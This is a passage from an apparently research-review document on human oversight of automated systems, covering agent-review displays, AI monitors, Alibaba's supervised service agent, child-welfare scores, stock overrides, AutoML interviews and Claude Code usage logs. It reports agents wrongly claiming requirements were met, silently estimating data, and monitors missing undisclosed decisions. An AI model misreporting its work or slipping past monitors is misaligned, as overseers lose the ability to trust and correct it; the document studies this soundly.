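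Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied finished work from an agent that looks things up on the web, in three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

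The third study compared two versions of the agent's display. The usual one was a long list of steps with screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, both linked to the evidence. Each person judged two right answers and two wrong ones with each display. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

| | Usual display | New display |
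|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting two correct answers. They found the same number of errors as before, somewhat faster, and felt more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The study is small, and participants could search the web, which may have narrowed the differences in the results. Even so, an analyst who felt this much more confident in a model with data leakage would probably be less likely to ask a colleague to check it.

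### What a reviewer has to see

The checklist's green ticks may be one reason for the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's record of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Reviewers could click through to the evidence, but they saw the agent's assessment first. A useful checkpoint needs evidence that would look different if the agent were wrong, such as the values in a column or the result of a test that someone else chose.

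A summary of an agent's method is a poor substitute for checking its work, because a sensible sequence of steps can include one that was badly executed. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of presenting an agent's work. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its sources, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the ranking is tentative. But people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, just as most people trusted the plausible currency plan.

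The reviewer also has to see decisions that nobody asked the agent to make. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from research. Dropping incomplete records changes which people an analysis describes, and replacing exact matching with a looser measure of similarity changes the meaning of a score.

The researchers tested whether AI monitors can find such decisions by making 500 changes to the behaviour of working software. The existing tests still passed after each change, so a reviewer who saw only the test results could not have detected it. The monitors generally did better when software first grouped the evidence by what the agent had done.

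The monitors still missed a lot. On another part of the benchmark, which uses decisions that real users later objected to, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure. A monitor's list of decisions would be useful but incomplete, and reviewers may treat it as complete, much as they may have done with the ticks. Sun and colleagues tested the monitors' accuracy but not whether they help people make better decisions.

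In the cancellation pipeline, a weak checkpoint would ask the analyst to approve a model based on its excellent score, sensible plan and lack of failed tests, even though the leaking model would have all three. A better checkpoint would show that the model depends heavily on the Churn Reason column, that this column is empty for every current customer, and how far the score falls without it. It would also ask whether staff fill in the column before or after a customer leaves, which the analyst can answer.

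The analyst then needs a way to act on the answer. MUSE users made more repairs when they could revise a step where they saw the warning, and participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study hesitated to make corrections that would undo their later work. A button that removes the column and reruns the search while keeping the analyst's other changes would avoid both problems.

The checkpoint should also appear rarely. A question about the source of a column deserves more care than another request to run a command, and the analyst is more likely to give it that care if they haven't already answered dozens of those requests. If the analyst doesn't know when staff fill in Churn Reason, the screen should show who does.

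## Field experiments and natural experiments on human intervention

Field experiments and natural experiments can measure how human intervention affects real customers, families and profits. In most of these studies, people override or take over from a finished system, so the results apply most directly to deployment. Two also involve earlier stages. In one, a fault corrupted a model's features, and in the other, people adjusted the forecasts that a stocking algorithm used.

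### Supervising an agent at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. For the last 17 days of the month, Alibaba gave an AI agent to 302 randomly chosen workers, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Records from the two weeks before let the researchers compare how each group's results changed.

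The agent handled only standardised requests, which made up about 6% of all chats. It identified the problem, asked questions and proposed a solution from the company's standard procedures. A worker watched these chats and could take over at any time, so the human was on the loop. Monitoring software also passed a chat to the worker if the request went beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers who had the agent still handled all other requests themselves.

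The table shows the effect of having the agent. An asterisk marks effects that are clearly different from zero.

| | All chats | Chats the agent could handle | Other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −3.1%* | −15.5%* | −1.8%* |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.06 | −0.41* | +0.09* |
| Customers who made contact again about the same issue within a week | +0.3 points | +2.3 points | +0.2 points |

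The agent made its own chats faster but less popular. It may also have left slightly more problems unsolved. The rise of 2.3 points in repeat contacts could be due to chance, but when Wang and colleagues used hourly instead of daily averages, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

Ratings rose for the chats that the agent took no part in. With the agent doing some of the work, people switched away from these chats less often and spent about six fewer seconds per chat on other things. These chats were so numerous that their small improvement offset the large fall in ratings for the agent's chats. Measuring only the agent's chats would have missed this benefit.

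### When taking over worked

Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people had handled from the start. They matched the chats on factors including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past record.

| Who took over, and why | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
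| Worker, after a technical alert | 44% | +21%* | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| Worker, after an alert about frustration | 9% | +50%* | +6.0 points* | −0.93* |
| Worker, before any alert | 12% | +10%* | −3.2 points | −0.52* |
| Nobody | 35% | −48%* | −0.6 points | −0.86* |

Both tables give changes in duration as ordinary percentages, converted from the published logarithmic estimates. Wang and colleagues read the estimates directly as percentages, which makes little difference for small changes but turns the 48% saving in the last row into 64.6%.

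Taking over after a technical alert took more time but preserved quality. The worker could do what the agent could not, and the alert usually came early, while the customer was still fairly calm.

Alerts about frustration tended to come late in the chat. By then the customer was annoyed, so solving the original problem was no longer enough. Workers also seemed to make less effort than they did after technical alerts. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0, and a language model judged them proactive in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on chats they thought they could not rescue. Pay may have contributed, since Alibaba paid for this type of chat by volume, apparently without the quality bonus it applied to other chats.

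The differences in effort are modest, though, and probably explain only part of the poor result. The comparison also makes these takeovers look worse than they were, because the researchers could match chats on the customer's first message but not on how annoyed the customer later became. A customer who lost patience with the agent might have given a person a low rating too.

Workers who took over before any alert got better results than those who waited for an alert about frustration. The gap in ratings could be due to chance, but the 9.2-point gap in repeat contacts is unlikely to be. Wang and colleagues conclude that timing matters most, because workers made about as much effort after early takeovers as after technical alerts. However, workers chose which chats to take over early and may have picked the ones they could save. To isolate the effect of timing, Alibaba would have to send alerts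 at random points in similar chats.

The chats that nobody took over may be the bigger problem. When each row is weighted by its share of chats, they account for about two-thirds of the fall in ratings, while chats with frustration alerts account for less than a fifth. Customers in the chats that nobody took over were no more likely to make contact again, so the agent probably solved their problems about as often as a person would have. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the agent's style. If so, the remedy is to change how the agent writes, because having supervisors take over every chat would lose the time the agent saves.

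Alibaba could also employ dedicated supervisors, who might notice trouble sooner. But they would spend their days with frustrated customers and could become less familiar with ordinary service work, and the company might lose the improvement in the other chats.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

At Alibaba, the worker could read the conversation and see that something was going wrong. A wrong prediction is harder to spot when the screen shows only a number. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines this situation at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation.

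From August 2016, a model gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from records of the family's earlier contact with public services. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. But a fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so some scores were wrong, although most were correct or close. The researchers later recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

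Staff investigated 66% of the calls that the model flagged as high risk, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They corrected scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the calls whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had good reasons to depart from the score.

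The staff had information the model lacked. They had heard the call, which was not an input to the score, and they could look up the correct family history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed, which fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need practice at the work itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

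The protection was incomplete. Staff still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families, although some may have needed investigation for other reasons. Below the highest range of scores, there was no comparable sign that staff corrected scores that were too high. The fault also did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the decisions.

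Staff apparently never discovered the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found it if the screen had shown the values behind each score, but warn that staff might instead have trusted those values and stopped checking the records. Overriding predictions can therefore limit the damage from a broken feature without repairing it. If staff record why they override a score, a developer could look for patterns, such as many overridden cases with the same unexpected zero.

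Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a later, better controlled trial of a similar tool. They randomly decided whether child-protection teams in a Colorado county could see a risk score for each family. Among the 4,681 children, those whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of possible harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that was only just statistically significant.

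The number of investigations stayed the same, and the teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. They heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, which summarised the family's history but left out the current allegation. When the score was available, the teams' notes more often mentioned custody, siblings and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool saved people from piecing together the family's history and let them concentrate on what the new allegation meant.

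The law did not allow a trial in which the model decided alone, so the researchers estimated how well it would have done, using assumptions that favoured it. Teams with the score still did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving people a score, but weaker evidence that people with a score protect children better than the model would alone.

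### Overriding stock decisions

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested overrides at a car parts retailer. Software recommended which slow-selling products to remove from each store. The retailer's merchants, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random.

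George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. New parts have little sales history for the software to learn from, but merchants can learn about them by talking to the makers. The makers know early on which parts are failing because they supply the car dealers, who handle most repairs while a car is under warranty. The average was negative because most of the products were established or declining, and the software already had the useful information about those.

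A later experiment let people intervene one step earlier. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied 24 merchants and 17,476 products at a car parts chain. The merchants could adjust a product's sales forecast before an algorithm used it to decide on stock. Profit was 4.92% higher than when the algorithm used its own forecasts.

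The two experiments had different tasks and products, and neither directly compared adjusting the software's inputs with changing its final decision. They are therefore not enough to conclude that people should adjust inputs and leave the final decision to software. That may still be right, since a merchant who knows that a part often fails can judge its total sales better than its sales in each of thousands of stores.

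The later experiment also shows why useful knowledge isn't always enough. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the new error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The adjustment reduces the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η), which means it must remove more variance than it adds. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 for two parts that actually sell 80 and 120. Changing the forecasts to 90 and 110 halves the errors. Changing them to 50 and 150 makes both errors larger, even though the merchant was right about which part would sell better. In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, so they reduced it overall.

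The tenth of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for 66% of the gain from merchants' adjustments, and the top fifth for 97%. Adjustments reduced profit on some low earners. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for about four-fifths of established products, regardless of earnings. The company could probably have kept nearly all the gain by asking merchants to review only the top fifth.

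Forecast accuracy did not reliably indicate profit either. The merchants' adjustments were especially profitable for parts from large suppliers, but they did not make the forecasts for those parts measurably more accurate. Evaluating the merchants only by forecast error would have missed much of their contribution.

### Conditions under which overriding helped

In all these cases, overriding worked best when people had information or abilities that the software lacked. People often have extra information, but using it well is harder. For example, judges see defendants in person and a bail algorithm does not. Yet *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random.

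One reason may be that people give their own judgement the same weight in every case. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes experiments by Balakrishnan and others in which people tended to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something important and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. The Colorado teams had this advantage because they knew the score ignored the current allegation.

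In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when they collected and used soft information (knowledge about a borrower that is hard to reduce to numbers). They added less when they were tired, distrusted algorithms or had interests that differed from the lender's. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a separate field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. The introduction to the special issue adds that overrides were most valuable when evaluators acted on inconsistencies in the algorithm's output.

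Other people's interests can also distort overrides. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports on managers at a car parts retailer who overrode 48% of a model's stocking recommendations. About four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. Some of the stores belonged to independent owners, who wanted to spend less on stock. Managers reduced the recommended stock in 37% of overrides for these stores, compared with 7% for the company's own stores, and often turned down products that would probably have sold. This suggests that a company should consider who benefits from an override as well as what the person making it knows, although the evidence does not come from an experiment.

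The direction of a change can also indicate whether it will help. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while large downward ones usually helped. Optimism is a plausible explanation. A company could require a written reason for upward changes, although the managers who gave in to store owners show that downward changes can also be wrong.

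A person's involvement can be valuable even if it doesn't improve the output. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a European savings bank gave some customers investment advice from an AI and others advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially for risky investments. This benefited them because the advice was good, but the banker's approval could have made bad advice more harmful.

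### What carries over to earlier stages

Private information probably matters when building a model as well as when using one. Like the hotline worker who has heard the call, an analyst who knows that staff fill in Churn Reason after a customer leaves has information that is not in the data the software uses. An analyst who merely prefers one algorithm to another has no such advantage, because the search can test both.

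The size of the benefit from overriding individual predictions does not carry over to data preparation. A hotline worker's override affects one family, and a merchant's affects one product, but deleting a column changes every prediction the model makes. A single correct intervention there could therefore do as much good as thousands of correct overrides, and a mistaken one could do as much harm. People also get fewer chances to practise, since a company might build a few models a year while a hotline takes calls every day.

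The evidence on late takeover applies only partly to machine learning pipelines. Alibaba's workers could not undo a customer's bad experience, but an analyst who finds a leak late in a model search can usually delete the column and start again. The delay mostly wastes computing and staff time, as in the earlier cost model. Once the model has chosen which customers receive offers, a late correction is more like the takeovers at Alibaba, because some of the customers it overlooked will already have left.

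## Interviews and surveys of machine learning practitioners

Researchers can use interviews and surveys to learn why a data scientist with a good automated tool goes back to building models by hand, which is rarely clear from experiments that measure whether people catch a planted fault. Most of the studies below are about AutoML. Their evidence dates from 2019 to 2022, before agents could write and run a whole pipeline, so participants were describing tools that searched for a model and left them most of the other work.

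### Preferred automation by stage

*How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (Wang, Liao et al., 2021) reports a May 2020 survey of employees at a multinational IT company. The survey drew responses from 217 people who had worked on machine learning projects, but only 75 finished it. The researchers divided a project into ten stages. For each stage they had worked on, respondents chose how much automation they would like in future.

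| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Average share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Does the task | 22% for levels 0 and 1 together |
| 1 | Runs functions on request | Chooses the methods and settings | |
| 2 | Proposes methods and settings | Approves or changes them before they run | 42% |
| 3 | Runs by itself and reports progress | Can step in at any time | 22% |
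| 4 | Decides and runs everything | Nothing | 14% |

Most respondents worked at level 0 but liked level 2 best, so they wanted far more automation than they had. Level 2 is a checkpoint with a human in the loop, while level 3 puts the human on the loop. Checkpoints may be less useful than their popularity suggests, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands that Claude Code showed them.

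Preferences also varied by stage and by role.

| Stage | Automation people wanted | Differences between roles |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Among the least, and some wanted none | All roles agreed |
| Acquiring and preparing data | At least level 1 | Some operations engineers wanted level 4 |
| Feature engineering | Among the most | Data scientists mostly chose level 2 or 3 |
| Building the model | Among the most | Domain experts preferred level 4, operations engineers level 3 |
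| Verifying the model | Less, and some wanted none | Data scientists mostly chose level 2 or 3 |
| Deployment | The most support for level 4, though another level was more popular | Most operations engineers chose level 4 |
| Monitoring | Less than in the technical stages | Few data scientists wanted level 4 |
| Making decisions with the model | Among the least | All roles agreed |

Respondents' wish to keep control of requirements fits the evidence that one sentence about the prediction date can stop some agents from using leaking columns. Wang and colleagues suggest that respondents had this wish because they could not picture software doing the work. The preference for automated feature engineering is riskier because this stage can reintroduce a leak, though a data scientist at level 2 or 3 would still have a chance to notice it.

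Survey respondents also rated which explanations they would need from an automated system. They gave the highest ratings to the system's confidence in its own choices, which would help with doubtful choices but not with silent errors made confidently. Expert data scientists considered explanations most important. "Citizen data scientists", who build models only occasionally and are the least likely to recognise a leak without help, considered them least important. Wang and colleagues think this may be because citizen data scientists' projects matter less to the business.

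### Whether users need full automation

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that users' needs provide "no rationale" for automating a whole project from start to finish. The survey supports the narrower claim that most of these respondents wanted a part in most stages. On average, only 14% chose full automation for a stage, and presumably fewer wanted it for every stage they worked on.

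But the average mainly reflects the views of data scientists and engineers, who made up most of the sample. Non-technical staff and domain experts, who know the subject but don't usually build models, disagreed with them and generally wanted level 3 or 4 for everything except requirements. If, for example, full automation appealed to 10% of 90 technical respondents and 50% of 10 domain experts, the overall figure would be only 14%.

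Wang and colleagues partly accept this point. They say that domain experts may be content with a closed, fully automated system for building models if its explanations are good enough. Users' needs are therefore a reason to automate at least one stage fully.

The survey also left out organisations that can't hire a data scientist, which perhaps have the strongest case for full automation. A small charity, for example, has to choose between an automated model and no model, whereas everyone in the sample worked for a company with plenty of experts. The survey covered what people preferred but not why, so its results can't distinguish a need for control from habit or pride in the work. The most secure finding is that respondents in every role, including the roles keenest on automation, wanted people to set the requirements.

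### The work AutoML left to people

Four interview studies give the reasons that the survey lacks. Wang, Weisz and colleagues (*Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science*, 2019) interviewed 20 data scientists at IBM. Only five had tried AutoML, so the researchers showed everyone a demonstration. Between October 2019 and March 2020, Xin, Wu and colleagues (*Whither AutoML?*, 2021) interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML in their work. Sun, Song and colleagues (*AutoML in The Wild*, 2023) interviewed 19 more users in mid-2022. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (*Fits and Starts*, 2021) interviewed 29 analysts and managers from organisations of many sizes. Eight were active users, ten were experimenting, and 11 knew about AutoML but did not plan to use it.

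Data preparation remained mostly manual. The users whom Xin and colleagues interviewed spent about half their time on it and did roughly 80% of the tasks by hand. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees said that combining data from different sources took 40% to 50% of the team's time. This limits how much time a faster model search can save. If a ten-week project includes five weeks of preparation and two weeks of search, an instant search would still leave eight weeks of work.

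Much of the preparation depended on knowledge that was not in the data. One data scientist in the 2019 interviews worked with insurance claims, which list procedures and billing codes. The claims do not directly record emergency room visits, so someone has to decide which combinations of codes count as a visit. Another data scientist needed a doctor's help because the records referred to the same drug in different ways. Once a person had supplied rules for cases like these, software could apply them to millions of records.

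AutoML also created new work. One user of a cloud service spent considerable time on each project rearranging data into the form the service required. Another exported a model with a reported accuracy of 94% but could not get close to that figure, and gave up on AutoML after hours of trying to understand the model's structure. A novice gained a few percentage points of performance but took longer than before, because the tool suggested so many unfamiliar types of model to explore.

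Sometimes people changed their behaviour to suit the software. Sun and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was testing a voice-controlled app. The automated service kept recognising "7 to 9" as "729", and she could not adjust it, so she asked her participants to say "7 to 9 AM" instead. This was a sensible fix for a small study, but the results came from people who had learned how to speak to the app, and it might work less well for new users.

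Some of the practitioners Sun and colleagues interviewed collected less personal data to protect privacy, or received data from which their organisation had already removed sensitive details such as gender. One pointed out that masking data can make a model less accurate. Masking can also make the model harder to check, since an analyst who doesn't know customers' gender can't easily test whether the model makes more mistakes about women than about men.

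Despite these burdens, users in Xin and colleagues' study rated AutoML's effect on their speed at about 4.1 out of 5 and its effect on model quality at about 3.9. One reviewed 50 models in the time that a team working by hand had needed for two or three. Another found that the tool chose good models they would have dismissed based on experience. Several used a quick automated run to check whether a project was worth pursuing, or whether something was wrong with the data, before spending more time.

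### Where people kept control

Users often narrowed the search before it began. One found that AutoML produced a needlessly complicated solution to a simple prediction problem, so they restricted it to a single type of model and got better results. Others excluded models that would take too long to train. These interventions take little effort, because a person makes them once and the software can then run unattended. However, they carry the same risk as a wrong guess in Bayesian optimisation, and the search cannot show whether an excluded model would have done better.

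Checking the result took more effort. Several people built a second model by hand and compared it with the automated one. This could expose the leak in the cancellation model if the analyst left Churn Reason out of the manual model, because the automated model would score far higher and prompt someone to investigate. If both models used the column, their similar scores would wrongly suggest that the automated model was sound.

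The same weakness affects a check that one of Sun and colleagues' interviewees described. Her company compared new automated credit scores with those from its existing model and became suspicious if the difference was large. This should catch a sudden failure, but it would miss any error the two models shared, and it might flag a new model for correcting the old one's mistakes.

Users had good reason not to leave such checks to the tool. One told Xin and colleagues about using a tool that detected leakage only when a column's correlation with the answer was about 99.99%. A threshold that high might catch a column that reveals the answer completely, but it would miss subtler leaks such as those in the hospital data, which raised the score only slightly.

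Six of the 16 users in Xin and colleagues' study went back to building models by hand when a project was critical. More information about the automated model did not necessarily change their minds. One user gave a tool top marks for transparency because it recorded every run and showed every model's structure. But the structures were so unusual that this user still could not predict how the models would behave, and felt unable to "put your signature on the models" without hands-on experience.

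This helps to explain why the AutoDS users had better models but less confidence in them. Someone who builds a model can give a manager or a regulator reasons for it, even if the model is slightly worse. Some of Sun and colleagues' interviewees avoided AutoML for medical decisions, partly because software can't take responsibility for a mistake. Responsibility is a legitimate reason to involve a person, but it doesn't make the person better at finding faults, so a manager who signs off a model without understanding it offers little protection against them.

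Some practitioners had goals other than accuracy. One data scientist in the 2019 interviews usually rebuilt models from published medical research, because hospitals preferred these models even to more accurate alternatives. Others wanted to know which factors were associated with an outcome and had little interest in predicting it. In both cases, an automated search for the highest score would optimize for the wrong goal, and only the person who set the actual goal could know that.

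### Trust between colleagues

Trust in a model depends partly on trust in whoever made it. Xin and colleagues asked one user whether they would have more confidence in a manual model or an automated one with the same performance, and the user said it depended on who had used the tool.

Crisan and Fiore-Gartland found that AutoML appeared to weaken trust between colleagues with different levels of expertise. Their interviewees worried that people without training would make serious mistakes and not realise it. One compared using models without understanding them to "giving a loaded gun to a child" and wanted only data scientists to have the tools. The wish to restrict access came up repeatedly.

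A likely reason is that AutoML lets people produce models without being able to judge them. When every model required weeks of coding, a finished model was some evidence that its builder understood the methods. With AutoML, a beginner's model can come with the same charts and scores as an expert's, so colleagues need another way to decide whether to trust it, such as checking the work themselves or asking who did it.

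The experts' fears may be exaggerated. In the AutoDS experiment, professionals who used the tool avoided mistakes that others made when writing their own code. But the experiment did not include beginners, and the tool would not have stopped anyone from choosing the wrong goal or including a column that leaks the target.

Restricting access has a drawback too. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees agreed that people with doctorates could always build a better model, but said they almost never had time. For a low-stakes forecast, the choice was often between an analyst's rough model and no model at all. A company could let analysts build what they like and require an expert's review only before a model affects customers, so that experts spend their limited time where mistakes would do the most harm.

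For *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2020) spent six months doing fieldwork with a corporate data science team, so they could observe how colleagues settle such doubts as well as ask about it. They describe four recurring tensions, over whether numbers are conclusive, whether findings fit people's intuitions, whether the data are credible, and whether anyone can understand the model. The team dealt with these through scepticism, assessment and judgements of credibility. Trust depended on negotiation and translation as well as calculation.

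Disagreement between a sales team and a data scientist can be useful when each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the cancellation model predicts that customers with the newest phones are the most likely to leave, which surprises the sales team. The model may have found a real pattern, or a column may be wrong. A salesperson might know that the company recently changed how it records upgrades, and the data scientist can test whether that explains the result.

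Negotiation can also lead people to trust a bad model. A data scientist in the 2019 interviews won over sceptical audiences by describing a real customer, a 25-year-old who ran regularly and therefore bought more shoes. A leaking cancellation model would provide equally good stories about former customers, because its input data include their reasons for leaving. Another interviewee in Xin and colleagues' study persuaded collaborators by comparing the automated model with a standard one. Such a comparison is better evidence than a story if the test data match real use.

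### Data problems that surface late

Some problems begin before the data scientist receives any data. In 2021, Sambasivan and others published interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa, and the United States, who worked on high-stakes uses such as health care. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes growing harm at later stages. Cascades were often avoidable, but hard to see and slow to appear. The causes included too little knowledge of the subject, poor documentation, and valuing work on models above work on data.

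The 92% should not be generalised to all machine learning projects, because these practitioners worked in demanding fields and often with scarce data. But the mechanism could arise almost anywhere. For example, call-centre staff at the phone company might have to choose a complaint category before they can close a call, and when busy might choose whichever is first on the list. An automated check would find nothing wrong because the entries are all valid. The data scientist would build a feature from them, and months later the company would learn that its offers address a complaint few customers had.

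The call-centre staff could have explained this quickly. But they may have no reason to if their manager judges them on how quickly they finish calls and nobody has told them what the categories are for. Asking them is therefore an intervention at the data stage, and a model builder can't replace it by studying the table more closely. It may also require paying for the time needed to record calls carefully.

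The people who run a model after deployment also know things that its builder doesn't. In 2022, Shankar and others reported interviews with 18 engineers who kept machine learning models running in products such as chatbots and autonomous vehicles. The engineers retrained models often, kept older versions to fall back on, and added simple rules to block known errors. On some teams, engineers took turns being on call. These measures let people limit the damage from a fault before they understand it, which is useful when the cause lies in data collected months earlier.

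The person who notices a fault may not be able to repair it. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees said that a person can recognise a clearly wrong forecast when an AutoML tool can't. Others said that an analyst who recognised one might not know what to do next, whereas a data scientist might. An analyst who can only notice the fault prevents little of the damage, so a company would gain more by giving the analyst a quick way to reach a data scientist than by asking either of them to monitor the model alone.

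### What agents have changed

The complaints about closed tools are probably the most dated. Users of commercial AutoML often could not see how it worked, export its models or change its methods. An agent writes ordinary code that a person can read and edit, and it accepts instructions in plain language. Many AutoML users could not have redirected a running search the way the engineers at Meta did.

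Projects still seem to need people who know what the data mean. In the MUSE experiment, people who built models with agents rarely acted on warnings that required judgement about the data. Agents can now clean and combine the data themselves, which may have made this problem harder to see. Data scientists who once spent weeks on that work had many chances to notice an odd column, but now they may see only the finished table.

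Some of the data scientists interviewed in 2019 expected automation to erode people's skills. One said that building a model teaches people things about the data that they would miss if software did everything, and others worried that new colleagues would never learn the fundamentals. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar accounts from developers who have lost familiarity with code that agents wrote. The worry has continued with these newer tools, though the evidence for lost skill is still weak.

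Another agent can now build a second model as a check in minutes, but this check may be less informative than it used to be. Two agents based on the same language model could choose the same leaking column for the same reason, while a person working by hand might have wondered when staff fill in that column. The comparison would be more useful if an analyst first told the second agent which information it may use.

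### Preferences, performance and job security

Interviews and surveys are weak evidence of how well people work with automation. Most of the AutoDS users who edited the generated code did not raise the score, although practitioners in these studies repeatedly said that human judgement improves automated models, and some gave convincing examples. People tend to remember improving a model and may never find out that they made one worse. Users who had abandoned AutoML were also less likely to take part in studies that recruited people for their experience with it.

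Respondents may also be protecting their jobs. One data scientist in the 2019 interviews tried AutoML on a problem he had already solved, and it did better than his model. He rebuilt his model on the tool's advice but then stopped using the tool. When he tried to explain why, he said it felt like cheating and that he might put himself "out of a job". Another interviewee, a manager, expected companies to need fewer data scientists and asked who would want to keep paying them $200,000 a year to repeat the same steps.

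Self-interest can't fully explain the practitioners' answers, because data scientists in the 2020 survey wanted more automation of feature engineering and model building, which are central to their profession. People concerned only with their jobs would have defended those stages first. Their claim that software can't replace knowledge of the subject is more suspect because it serves their interests. But evidence that doesn't rely on their opinions also supports it, such as the hotline workers who corrected faulty risk scores using what they had heard on the call.

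The claim that only data scientists should use AutoML has much less support of that kind. Most of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees were experts, and the researchers recommend asking the colleagues those experts wanted to exclude. Managers have interests too, and may underestimate the work that automation leaves behind when they count the salaries it could save. A company deciding who should review its models could test the experts' and managers' claims by giving data scientists and business analysts the same models with planted faults and recording which faults each group finds and can repair.

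## Usage logs and case reports from working pipelines

People may misdescribe how they work with automation, and usage logs offer a way to check. Logs record what hundreds of thousands of people approved, refused or interrupted, but usually not why. Case reports cover only a few projects, but they often include the reason someone stepped in and what happened next.

### Approving less and interrupting more

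Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the coding agent from the experiment with dangerous commands. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

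Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

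The Decoder, a technology news site, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same data, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. The interruption rate nearly doubled, from 5% to 9% of turns, but a typical session has only about four turns, so this is a rise from roughly one interruption every five sessions to one every three. Part of the rise may also come from the change in settings, because users who turn approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. From the start, the people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from those who gave up after ten.

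On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. One of Anthropic's own models classified the reasons for the agent's questions and for people's interruptions, and the table gives the most common of each.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
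|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
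| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

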